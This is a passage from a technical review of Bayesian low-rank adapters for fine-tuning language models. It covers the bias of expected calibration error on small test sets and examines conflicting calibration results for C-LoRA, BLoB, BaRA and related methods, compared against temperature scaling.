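The college chemistry and physics tests are also very small. Rahmati and colleagues report accuracies consistent with averages over three runs on 100 questions, and Wang and colleagues report accuracies consistent with 96 questions. On so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model has a large measured ECE.

To see why, take a bin with $n_b$ questions and a confidence of $p_b$. If the model is perfectly calibrated, each answer is right with probability $p_b$, so the share of right answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)/n_b}$ around $p_b$. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, so gaps above and below $p_b$ add up instead of cancelling. For a roughly normal variable, the average absolute gap is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ questions gives

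$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sum_b \sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) uses the same normal approximation for its baseline and warns that it can be too low for very small test sets. If the questions are spread evenly over $K$ bins and the accuracy $p$ is similar in each, the formula reduces to $0.80\sqrt{K\,p(1-p)/N}$. C-LoRA's accuracy was 41% on chemistry and 31% on physics. For 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would then have the following average ECE:

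| Accuracy | 11 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 12% | 14% |
| 41% | 13% | 15% |

An even spread is the worst case, and is unrealistic for the usual 15 equal-width bins. Confidence on a four-option question is at least 25%, and a perfectly calibrated model with 31% accuracy has an average confidence of 31%, so most of its questions must fall into a few bins near the bottom. With a more plausible spread, the formula gives about 11% at 41% accuracy and about 8% at 31%. The result varies by about 3 percentage points between sets of 100 questions.

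On chemistry, Rahmati and colleagues report an ECE of 12.5% for C-LoRA and 12.6% for BLoB. A perfectly calibrated model could easily have scored the same, so these results are not evidence that either method is miscalibrated or that one is better. On physics, their ECEs of 18.2% and 17.6% are well above what chance alone would produce, as are the plain adapter's 29.7% and 36.2% on the two subjects. Averaging over three training runs doesn't remove the problem, because every run uses the same 100 questions and the bias has the same sign each time. BLoB's chemistry result varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, which could make it look more precise than it is.

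Larger test sets reduce the bias slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. On OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 80% and most of its confidences near 1 would still have an ECE of about 4%. Rahmati and colleagues report 3.8% for BLoB and 4.0% for C-LoRA on this dataset, so an improvement in calibration would hardly show up in ECE.

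### Published work on the bias of ECE

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the bias by simulating perfectly calibrated predictions with the same spread of confidence as a real image classifier. ECE with 15 bins and 200 examples was consistently well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true miscalibration grew. This makes sense because when accuracy is far below confidence in a bin, chance rarely changes the sign of the gap. With fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was above 10%, and detecting 2% miscalibration took more than 10,000 examples.

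The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. This led to the same choice as a more careful estimate for only three classifiers, compared with seven when they used their own version of ECE.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives the bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of this squared ECE is proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of examples. With 15 bins and 100 examples it is 0.025, and the square root of that is 0.16. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) calls this bias a "noise floor" and proves that a perfectly calibrated model's expected ECE never falls to zero if the bins get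 narrower as the data grow, so that the number of examples in each stays limited.

Using fewer bins reduces the error that sampling noise adds to ECE, but it can hide real errors. Suppose half of the questions in a bin have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.61, and the other half have a confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.81. The average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.71, so the bin's gap is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only reduce the apparent error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats the effects of binning and limited data as separate biases. Here, binning lowers ECE and limited data raises it, so a reported ECE can be too high or too low.

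There are better estimators of calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of examples always gave less bias than bins of equal width. They recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Berta and colleagues use an estimator without bins, which learns to recalibrate the model on part of the data and measures how much this helps on the rest. On average, its estimate can't exceed the true calibration error, which makes it safer for claiming that a model is miscalibrated. But it could miss miscalibration on a small test set, which leaves little data for learning the recalibration.

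A simple simulation can test for miscalibration with any version of ECE. For each question, it draws a random outcome that is "right" with a probability equal to the model's confidence, then computes the ECE of these outcomes. If the real ECE lies within the range of a thousand such simulated values, the test set gives no evidence of miscalibration. NLL and the Brier score are also noisy on small test sets, but they are plain averages over questions and don't have ECE's upward bias.

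### A test procedure

A test of input-dependent uncertainty should give every method the same number of labels. With 640 labelled questions, a plain adapter might train on 512 and use the other 128 to fit a temperature, while a method that needs no held-out data could train on all 640. Samplawski and colleagues took 30,164 validation questions for Winogrande from its largest training set. That many labels are ideal for fitting a temperature, but anyone who had them would fine-tune on more than 640 examples, so the comparison favours temperature scaling.

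Researchers also use validation data to decide when to stop training, and they should apply the same rule to every method. Rahmati and colleagues trained the baselines for 5,000 steps and C-LoRA for 1,500 on most datasets, and training length can itself affect calibration. They chose C-LoRA's checkpoints partly by validation ECE. On the 128 validation questions of Winogrande-small, even a perfectly calibrated model with 67% accuracy would have an ECE of about 8%, so much of the difference between two checkpoints could be chance. NLL would be a more stable criterion. Researchers should not use the test questions for any of these choices.

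The baseline to beat is a plain adapter with temperature scaling. Rahmati and colleagues applied temperature scaling to BLoB and C-LoRA but not to the plain adapter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement could have come from fitting a single temperature. Scaling the Bayesian methods is still useful because the comparison then depends less on average confidence and more on how confidence varies between questions.

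Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and three may not be enough. C-LoRA's ECE on Winogrande-small averaged 6.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for that average extends about 10 points in either direction, and it covers only the variation between training runs. To account for the limited number of test questions, one can resample the questions at random many times and recompute the difference between two methods each time.

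Papers should report AUROC or an abstention curve alongside accuracy, ECE and NLL. Wang and colleagues and Rahmati and colleagues report neither, and Samplawski and colleagues add only the Brier score. With two answer options, temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, so a Bayesian method has to exceed the plain adapter's AUROC. Because the methods make different mistakes, it also helps to compare them on one fixed set of answers, such as the plain adapter's, and measure how well each method's probabilities for those answers separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

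The last step is to switch off the input-dependent part and leave everything else in place. Rahmati and colleagues did a version of this by training C-LoRA's small random matrix without the network that takes the input, so that all questions shared one distribution. Their change removes the input's effect on both the mean and the spread. To isolate the spread, one could keep the trained network's means but replace its standard deviations in each layer with their averages over the training questions. If AUROC and NLL stay the same, computing a separate spread for each question does not help.

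## Shared and input-dependent methods compared

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether making the weight distribution depend on the question improves the uncertainty estimates. In its own paper, C-LoRA had a lower average ECE than BLoB, which uses one distribution for every question. When two other teams ran C-LoRA, its average ECE was about twice BLoB's.

Most of these experiments follow the same protocol. The researchers fine-tune a separate adapter on each of six datasets: Winogrande-small, Winogrande-medium, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They then test the OpenBookQA adapter under distribution shift, on ARC, chemistry and physics questions. The adapters have rank 8, each training step uses four examples, and most results are averages over three training runs. Most of the Bayesian methods average ten samples at test time.

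### The original C-LoRA results

Rahmati and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B. The table gives the ECE in percent. For the last column, they removed the network that processes the input, so C-LoRA's small random matrix has the same distribution for every question.

| Dataset | Plain adapter | BLoB | C-LoRA | C-LoRA without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 29.76 | 11.23 | 6.86 | 18.12 |
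| ARC-Challenge | 30.60 | 10.77 | 8.83 | 19.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.49 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 9.54 |
| Winogrande-medium | 23.01 | 4.52 | 3.71 | 12.21 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.30 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 8.42 |
| BoolQ | 5.93 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.34 |
| Average | 19.68 | 6.02 | 4.88 | 11.54 |

C-LoRA's clearest lead over BLoB is 4.4 points, on Winogrande-small. Even that lead is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, because C-LoRA's three runs varied so much. On four of the other five datasets, the two methods are within a point of each other.

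BLoB did better on the other measures. It was more accurate on five of the six datasets, by 1.2 points on average over all six. It also had the lower NLL on four datasets and tied on a fifth. C-LoRA had the lower NLL only on Winogrande-small (0.63 against 0.66). These results don't fit the paper's claim that C-LoRA consistently outperforms earlier methods.

C-LoRA's shorter training, rather than its input dependence, could also explain part of its lower ECE. On Winogrande-small, C-LoRA trains for 1,500 steps, or about 12 passes through the data, while BLoB trains for 5,000 steps, or about 39 passes.

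When Rahmati and colleagues ran each model once with its mean weights, C-LoRA's average ECE was 6.3% and BLoB's was 13.1%. Sampling lowered BLoB's ECE by 7.1 points but C-LoRA's by only 1.4. Most of C-LoRA's advantage therefore existed before its learned spread had any effect at test time. It could come from the shorter training or from the mean weights, which in C-LoRA also depend on the input.

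Sampling lowered C-LoRA's accuracy on all six datasets. It improved the NLL by 0.01 on three of them and worsened it by 0.01 to 0.06 on the other three. If the spread were wide mainly on the questions the model gets wrong, one would expect a clearer gain in NLL.

Sampling helped more on the chemistry and physics questions, where C-LoRA's NLL fell from 1.43 to 1.31 and from 1.54 to 1.42, respectively. But almost any added noise would help a model this overconfident, and BLoB's NLL also fell, to 1.35 and 1.46. Giving all four options equal probability would score 1.39, which is better than either method's result on physics.

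### After temperature scaling

Temperature scaling removes much of the difference in overall confidence, so it helps to show where C-LoRA's lead came from. Rahmati and colleagues fitted one temperature for each version of the two methods, with these effects on the ECE in percent:

| Method | Winogrande-small, before | After | Average of six, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, mean weights | 21.22 | 13.54 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
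| BLoB, 10 samples | 11.23 | 5.10 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| C-LoRA, mean weights | 7.16 | 4.00 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| C-LoRA, 10 samples | 6.86 | 5.18 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

With ten samples, C-LoRA's lead on Winogrande-small disappears, and its average lead shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2. So most of the original difference was in overall confidence, which one number fitted afterwards could correct. C-LoRA's mean weights with a temperature give the best result in the table. That version doesn't sample weights at test time, so its good calibration can't come from sampling weights whose spread varies between questions.

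Temperature scaling also raised the ECE in some cases, for example from 4.0% to 6.3% for sampled C-LoRA on OpenBookQA. Rahmati and colleagues suggest that sampling already flattens the probabilities and that scaling then flattens them too much. This can't be the whole explanation, because a temperature fitted to probabilities that are already too flat should be below 1 and sharpen them. The temperature is also fitted to minimise NLL, which doesn't necessarily minimise ECE.

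### Removing the input from C-LoRA

The last column of the first table seems to be the best evidence for input dependence, but the network removed there also sets the mean weights. Removing it raised the average ECE from 4.9% to 11.5%, and raised the ECE under shift on all four test sets (on physics, from 18.2% to 26.0%). With the mean weights alone, when neither version samples, the ECE on Winogrande-small was still 23.8% without the network and 7.2% with it. Rahmati and colleagues also don't say whether the version without the network trained for 1,500 steps or 5,000.

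Another comparison casts doubt on whether the network explains all of C-LoRA's improvement. *C-LoRA* also tests a simpler shared distribution, a diagonal matrix with eight random numbers per layer. Its average ECE was 17.2%, not far below the plain adapter's 19.7%. ScalaBL has the same form, and *BaRA* reports an average ECE of 5.4% for it on the same base model. The two versions differ in their starting values and other training details, which apparently affect ECE by more than the 6.7 points between C-LoRA and its version without the network. A better-trained shared matrix might therefore have closed much of that 6.7-point gap.

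### Later runs by other teams

Two later papers include C-LoRA as a baseline on newer models. *BaRA* used Qwen2.5-7B, trained every method for 5,000 steps and kept the final checkpoint. It used the official code for C-LoRA. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test their method, DALorRA, which has one distribution for all questions. The table gives the average ECE over the six datasets, in percent.

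| Experiment | Plain adapter | BLoB | C-LoRA | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 19.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 (C-LoRA) |
| *BaRA*, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.12 | 3.69 | 8.14 | 2.58 (BaRA) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 4.1 (DALorRA) |

Each paper's own method ranks first in that paper's results. BLoB, which none of these papers introduced, was consistent, reducing ECE by 61% to 69% relative to the plain adapter in all three experiments. C-LoRA reduced it by 75% in its own paper, but by only 20% in the Qwen experiment and 27% in the Llama experiment.

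C-LoRA did especially poorly on Winogrande-small. On Llama, it hardly improved calibration, with an ECE of 16.84% against 17.02% for the plain adapter and 8.84% for BLoB. Its NLL was slightly worse than the plain adapter's (0.99 against 0.88).

BaRA also depends on the input and did best on Qwen, so these results don't show that input dependence is harmful. Its lead over BLoB came from the two Winogrande sets and ARC-Challenge. BLoB's ECE was slightly lower on the other three datasets. With a larger adapter, at rank 16, BLoB's average ECE fell to 2.98%, which reduced BaRA's lead from 1.1 points to 0.4, although BLoB then had nearly twice as many trainable parameters.

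### Contradictory results under shift

The two later papers disagree most about unfamiliar questions. These are the ECEs, in percent, of adapters fine-tuned on OpenBookQA:

| Test set | BLoB, Qwen | C-LoRA, Qwen | BLoB, Llama | C-LoRA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4.46 | 4.44 | 7.02 | 7.06 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.35 | 1.32 | 5.12 | 5.63 |
| Chemistry | 16.21 | 14.10 | 14.79 | 26.48 |
| Physics | 16.93 | 15.59 | 12.34 | 30.28 |

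On Qwen, C-LoRA has the lower average, 8.86% against 9.99%. Three quarters of that difference comes from chemistry and physics, which have about 100 questions each, and differences of one or two points on such small sets could easily be chance. Laplace-LoRA, which uses a shared distribution, averaged 8.25%, close to BaRA's 8.05%. The accuracy differences are just as unreliable. BaRA's accuracy on chemistry was 1.0 percentage point higher than BLoB's, a difference of about one question.

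The differences on Llama are too large to dismiss in this way. C-LoRA's ECE was 12 points higher than BLoB's on chemistry and 18 points higher on physics. Its NLL on physics was 1.88, against 1.28 for BLoB. If computing the spread from the question reliably raised uncertainty on unfamiliar material, the effect should have appeared in these two subjects.

### A test with AUROC

Only one comparison of C-LoRA with shared methods in these papers includes AUROC. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA's free-text trivia questions. Each method generated answers with several weight samples, and its confidence was how often those answers exactly matched one another.

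| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 62.6 | 10.1 | 78.4 |
| TFB | 63.5 | 5.5 | 80.7 |
| BLoB | 64.4 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| DALorRA | 66.9 | 5.2 | 82.1 |

All three shared methods had a higher AUROC than C-LoRA. This is evidence that a shared distribution can tell questions apart, but it doesn't isolate the effect of where C-LoRA puts its uncertainty. If a method's noise is narrow, its samples agree on nearly every question, and the resulting ties pull the AUROC towards 50%. C-LoRA might therefore have scored better with more noise in the same pattern. Exact matching also counts two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement.

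### BaRA's global and local factors

An ablation in *BaRA* uses the six datasets to compare the method's shared global factors with its input-dependent local ones.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global factors only | 87.58 | 6.62 | 0.42 |
| Local factors only | 88.62 | 4.54 | 0.30 |
| Both | 88.65 | 3.73 | 0.27 |

Local factors did better than global ones on every measure, and the full method, BaRA, did best. But the last row of the table gives BaRA an ECE of 3.73%, while the main results give an average of 2.58% for what should be the same method. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from adding global factors to local ones and about as large as BaRA's lead over BLoB, whose ECE is 3.69%.

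The comparison between global and local factors has the same weakness as the C-LoRA ablation, because the local factors change the adapter's average output as well as its spread. The version with only global factors may also be a weak example of a shared method, because ScalaBL's average ECE on the same model and datasets was 3.95%, lower than that of the version with only local factors.

BaRA's improvement over BLoB on Winogrande-small looks reliable. Its ECE was 3.5%, against 7.9% for BLoB, and the three runs of each method varied by only about half a point. BaRA's ECE also stayed between 3.5% and 4.3% in a test of five priors. The accuracies in that test suggest that it used the same dataset.

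The cause of the improvement is less clear. *BaRA* attributes it to the method's ability to use fewer components on some inputs. At rank 8, about 34% of the component values were below 0.1, compared with 5% in a plain adapter. The paper also shows which words in sample texts activate more components, but it doesn't test whether the number of active components predicts wrong answers.

### BaLoRA's results outside language

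Coscia and colleagues report only accuracy for language models, and they don't compare BaLoRA with BLoB or C-LoRA. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on a large mixture of common-sense questions and found average relative improvements over a plain adapter of about 3% on Llama-2-7B and 5% on Llama-3-8B. They describe this as a controlled comparison under identical settings, but the plain adapter's scores exactly match those they cite from an earlier paper elsewhere in the article, so some settings may have differed.

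Their calibration results are for image classification with a large vision model. DoRA, the second baseline, is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Dataset | LoRA | DoRA | BaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.25 | 4.45 | 4.12 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3.39 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| Oxford Flowers-102 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

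BaLoRA has the lowest ECE on two datasets, and a plain or DoRA adapter is better on the other two. All the differences are small, and the paper reports neither the variation between training runs nor whether BaLoRA sampled weights in this test. If BaLoRA used its deterministic mode, the input-dependent noise level had no effect on these predictions.

The materials science experiment comes closer to the main question because it checks whether uncertainty is higher where errors are larger. Coscia and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict the band gap, an electronic property related to conductivity, of porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks. They used BaLoRA to make 100 predictions for each material, each with different noise, and took the variance of these predictions as the uncertainty estimate. They computed the Spearman correlation between the variance and the squared error,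 which is 1 if the materials rank in the same order on both measures and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

BaLoRA's correlation was 0.346, compared with 0.309 for an ensemble of plain adapters and 0.259 for an ensemble of DoRA adapters. It also needed only one fine-tuning run, a practical advantage over an ensemble. Coscia and colleagues call all three correlations moderate. They also found that BaLoRA's estimate improved with more predictions per material, so some of its lead may come from using 100 predictions for each.

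Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the input-dependent noise level, because BaLoRA's variance would still differ between materials if the noise level were constant. A constant-noise version of BaLoRA would have been a more informative baseline than an ensemble.

### Why the experiments disagree about C-LoRA

The stopping rule is the most convincing explanation for the Qwen result. In the original experiments, C-LoRA trained for at most 2,000 steps, and Rahmati and colleagues selected a checkpoint partly by its ECE on held-out questions. On Qwen, it trained for 5,000 steps with no checkpoint selection. Its accuracy on Winogrande-small was the highest of all ten methods, at 80.0%, but its ECE was 16.4%. A model trained for too long would show a similar combination of high accuracy and poor calibration.

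C-LoRA's design may make it more sensitive to long training. According to an appendix to the C-LoRA paper, a sigmoid function keeps each standard deviation in the random matrix below 1. The means have no such limit, and only the KL penalty restrains them. If they keep growing, the noise becomes small in comparison, and averaging over samples lowers confidence less. This is a guess, because nobody has reported how the means and standard deviations change over 5,000 steps.

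It is less clear whether the stopping rule explains the Llama result. Zhang and colleagues trained DALorRA for 5,000 steps, but say only that C-LoRA follows its original setting. If that setting includes the shorter training and the choice of checkpoint, the Llama result must have another cause.

The base model could matter too, since no other team has reported a new run of C-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B. Zhang and colleagues do have a table for that model, but its C-LoRA and BLoB figures match the original paper's, including the standard deviations, except that C-LoRA's ECE on Winogrande-small is 7.86% instead of 6.86%. This looks like a copying error, and it makes DALorRA's 7.84% the lowest ECE in the table for that dataset when C-LoRA's should be.

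BLoB's results did carry over between teams. On LLaMA2-7B, its average ECE was 6.0% in the C-LoRA paper and 5.9% in *BaRA*. Putting the papers' results for this model together gives the following averages:

| Method | Weight distribution | Average ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DALorRA | shared | 4.3 |
| C-LoRA | input-dependent | 4.9 |
| BaRA | input-dependent | 5.1 |
| ScalaBL | shared | 5.4 |
| BLoB | shared | 5.9 to 6.0 |

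The training sets differed. Rahmati and colleagues held out a fifth of each one and trained on about 2,000 BoolQ examples, while Zhang and colleagues list 9,427. Still, the results of the shared and input-dependent methods overlap, and their whole range is smaller than the difference between C-LoRA's results on LLaMA2-7B and on Qwen.

Tuning probably explains some of the disagreement as well. Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to adjust it to a new model. For example, Rahmati and colleagues measured an ECE of 45.9% on ARC-Easy for Laplace-LoRA, one of their baselines. They acknowledge that their results for it are substantially worse than the published ones, and suspect that the adapters they started from were poor. On the same dataset, its ECE was 33.8% in the Qwen experiments and 5.3% in the Llama ones. C-LoRA has an extra network in every layer and a separate optimiser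 for its KL penalty, so it has many settings that might not suit a new model.

Small test sets explain very little of the disagreement. C-LoRA's lead over BLoB on shifted questions with Qwen is unreliable because those test sets are small, but Winogrande has 1,267 test questions, far too many for chance to explain the difference between an ECE of 8% and one of 16%.

An experiment could separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the method by training BLoB and C-LoRA on the same model, each once for 1,500 steps with a selected checkpoint and once for 5,000 steps without selection. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

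## When Bayesian adapters repay their cost

Averaging over ten sampled adapters takes about ten times the computation of a single prediction, while temperature scaling adds almost none. A Bayesian adapter is therefore worth using only if it beats a plain adapter with a fitted temperature. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, which Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International published in June 2026, makes this comparison across many models and datasets.

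The benchmark covers nine methods: a plain adapter, the same adapter with weight decay, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten adapters, dropout at test time, Laplace-LoRA, TFB, BLoB and ScalaBL. None of them computes its weight distribution from the input, although C-LoRA, which does, had been public for a year. The results can therefore help readers decide when a Bayesian adapter is worth using, but they don't show whether making the distribution depend on the input adds anything.

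The text models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The benchmark uses Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for questions about images. All adapters have rank 8 in the main experiments, the sampling methods average ten samples, and the results are means over four training runs. Samplawski and colleagues add the Boolean circuits and the radiology images of SLAKE to the usual question sets. They also add MathVerse (mathematics problems with diagrams), MMStar (questions that require looking at a picture) and SymbolicRegressionQA, in which the model sees the graph of a function and picks its formula from four options.

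### Results on OpenBookQA

The older test of these methods is calibration on familiar question sets such as OpenBookQA. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on OpenBookQA for each Qwen3 model size, in billions of parameters.

| Method | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 1.213 | 0.637 | 0.613 | 0.350 | 0.281 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.782 | 0.506 | 0.292 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
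| BLoB | 0.741 | 0.506 | 0.294 | 0.217 | 0.159 |
| TFB | 0.909 | 0.535 | 0.429 | 0.268 | 0.188 |

At 1.7 billion parameters and above, temperature scaling and BLoB are within 0.004 of each other, and TFB is worse than both at every size. Temperature scaling needed 500 labelled validation questions, but it runs the model only once per question.

Laplace-LoRA's calibration was erratic. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its ECE was 7.1% on OpenBookQA but 42.9% on ARC-Challenge. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 87.9%, so it must have been severely underconfident there.

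### Headroom and the amount of data

Samplawski and colleagues use "headroom" to mean how much fine-tuning improves on the pretrained model, and OpenBookQA and ARC have very little of it. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, and even that gain is doubtful because another table in the paper lists the fine-tuned accuracy as 91.2%. If the adapter has learned almost nothing new, a distribution over its weights is mainly a compute-intensive way to correct the model's confidence.

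The next table compares headroom with the NLL of four methods, using the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before and after (%) | Plain | Temperature | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 51.1, 76.0 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 91.2, 91.8 | 0.833 | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 50.2, 51.3 | 4.757 | 1.136 | 1.218 | 1.072 |
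| SLAKE | 1,681 | 78.9, 89.2 | 0.980 | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.265 |
| Boolean circuits | 10,000 | 38.7, 84.2 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.356 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 67.3, 96.6 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 |

Headroom doesn't predict where the Bayesian methods help. The circuits and SymbolicRegressionQA have plenty of headroom, but with 10,000 training examples the plain adapter is already well calibrated, and both Bayesian methods make its NLL worse. On the four smaller datasets, the plain adapter is badly overconfident and every remedy helps a lot. BLoB never beats temperature scaling by more than 0.02.

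The MathVerse results are the strongest evidence for a Bayesian adapter in this table. ScalaBL had the lowest NLL and an accuracy of 58.4%, seven points above the plain adapter. The gain amounts to about 22 of the 315 test questions, so chance could account for some of it, but BLoB and the ensemble also gained more than five points. Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong answer, so only the other methods can raise accuracy.

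The circuits also leave less room for improvement than the pretrained model's accuracy of 38.7% suggests. The questions have two options, so that score is worse than guessing. In another experiment, several 4-billion-parameter adapters trained only on formulas scored exactly 61.3% on the circuits in every run. A model would get that score by always giving the more common answer, and 38.7% by always giving the other. The pretrained model probably always gave the less common answer, so about half of its 45.5-point improvement required no skill at reading circuits.

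### The effect of training-set size

Winogrande allows a cleaner test, because its training sets are nested and share the same test questions. These are the NLLs for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
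| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |

The advantage over the plain adapter is largest with 160 training examples and nearly disappears with 10,234. With the larger set, ScalaBL is slightly worse, and its accuracy is 82.5%, compared with 85.9% for the plain adapter. ScalaBL uses only a few random numbers per layer, which may restrict the adapter too much once there is enough data.

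A method can improve greatly on the plain adapter without giving informative confidences. With 640 examples, giving all the plain adapter's answers a constant confidence of 76% would result in an NLL of 0.55, better than anything in that column. With 2,558 examples, BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA all beat a constant confidence equal to their own accuracy, but temperature scaling does not. BLoB was also more accurate than the plain adapter at that size (82.6% against 81.3%). So the strongest result for Bayesian adapters on Winogrande is at a few thousand examples.

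The comparison may have been unfair to temperature scaling, however, even though the temperature was fitted on 30,164 validation questions. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 10,234 training examples, temperature scaling raised the NLL from 0.650 to 0.694 and the ECE from 8.2% to 11.6%. A single parameter is unlikely to overfit 30,164 labels, so the validation questions probably differ from the test questions. If the validation questions are easier, the fitted temperature would be too low for the test.

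The benchmark also doesn't include a plain adapter trained for fewer than the full 5,000 steps. Stopping early might remove some of the overconfidence on the small training sets without extra computation.

Another risk with small models is that choosing a method by ECE alone can select one that has learned nothing. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 640 examples, BLoB had the lowest ECE of the nine methods (1.6%), but its accuracy (50.1%) and NLL (0.694) were no better than a coin toss. The plain adapter reached 57.4% accuracy. BLoB may have failed to learn because its KL penalty outweighed a weak training signal.

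### Noise, new subjects and new notation

Temperature scaling also did about as well as the Bayesian methods in the noisy-image test described earlier. Samplawski and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter image model and evaluated each of the four training runs ten times because the added noise is random. Accuracy fell for every method as the noise increased, so none of them made the model resistant to noise.

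Results on new subjects favour temperature scaling more clearly. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Averaged over the five subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model's NLL was 0.77 with temperature scaling, 0.80 with ScalaBL, 0.89 with BLoB, 0.99 with TFB and 1.24 with the plain adapter. Temperature scaling also had the lowest average of all nine methods on the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models. The temperature came from OpenBookQA's validation questions, so the method needed no examples from the new subjects.

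Temperature scaling helped where the plain adapter was already overconfident on familiar questions. But when the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on logic formulas, its ECE on new formulas was only 2.5%, which left little for a temperature to correct. On circuits, the same adapter had an ECE of 26.6%, and temperature scaling raised it to 29.3%. TFB had an ECE of only 6.4% on circuits, but on formulas it lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 80.9% and raised the NLL from 0.288 to 0.413.

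Results for the 8-billion-parameter model show again why accuracy and calibration need separate checks. After training on formulas, the model got 74.0% of the circuits right with BLoB and 64.5% with the plain adapter, but its calibration was worse with BLoB (an ECE of 14.5% against 10.8%).

### Choosing which examples to label

Uncertainty can also guide the collection of training data, a procedure known as active learning. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA with the 8-billion-parameter image model. They start with ten randomly chosen labelled questions and repeat these steps:

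1. Train a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on all the questions labelled so far.
2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled questions at random and score each one. The point-estimate methods use entropy, and the Bayesian ones use mutual information.
3. Label the ten questions with the highest scores and add them to the training set.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did best, ensembles and TFB also did well, and BLoB was only about as good as dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small random subspace prevents overfitting when there are few labels. They suspect Laplace-LoRA did badly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

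The paper presents this experiment as a stronger case for Bayesian adapters than the calibration tests, but the results don't establish that these methods choose better questions. With a batch size of four, the first round goes through the same ten examples 400 times, so a plain adapter would be very overconfident whichever questions it was trained on. The Bayesian methods might have had a lower NLL even if the questions had been chosen at random. Training every method on the same random questions would separate the effect of choosing better questions from that of reducing overconfidence.

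ScalaBL's ranking also reverses when labels are plentiful. After training on all 10,000 examples of the same dataset, it had the highest NLL of the nine methods (0.141, against 0.092 for the plain adapter).

### Added parameters

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at rank 8, BLoB's standard deviations add $8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$ numbers to the plain adapter's 65,536. Counting one bias for each hidden unit and output, C-LoRA's small network, with 8 inputs, 64 hidden units and 128 outputs, adds

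$$(8 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 128 + 128) = 576 + 8{,}320 = 8{,}896$$

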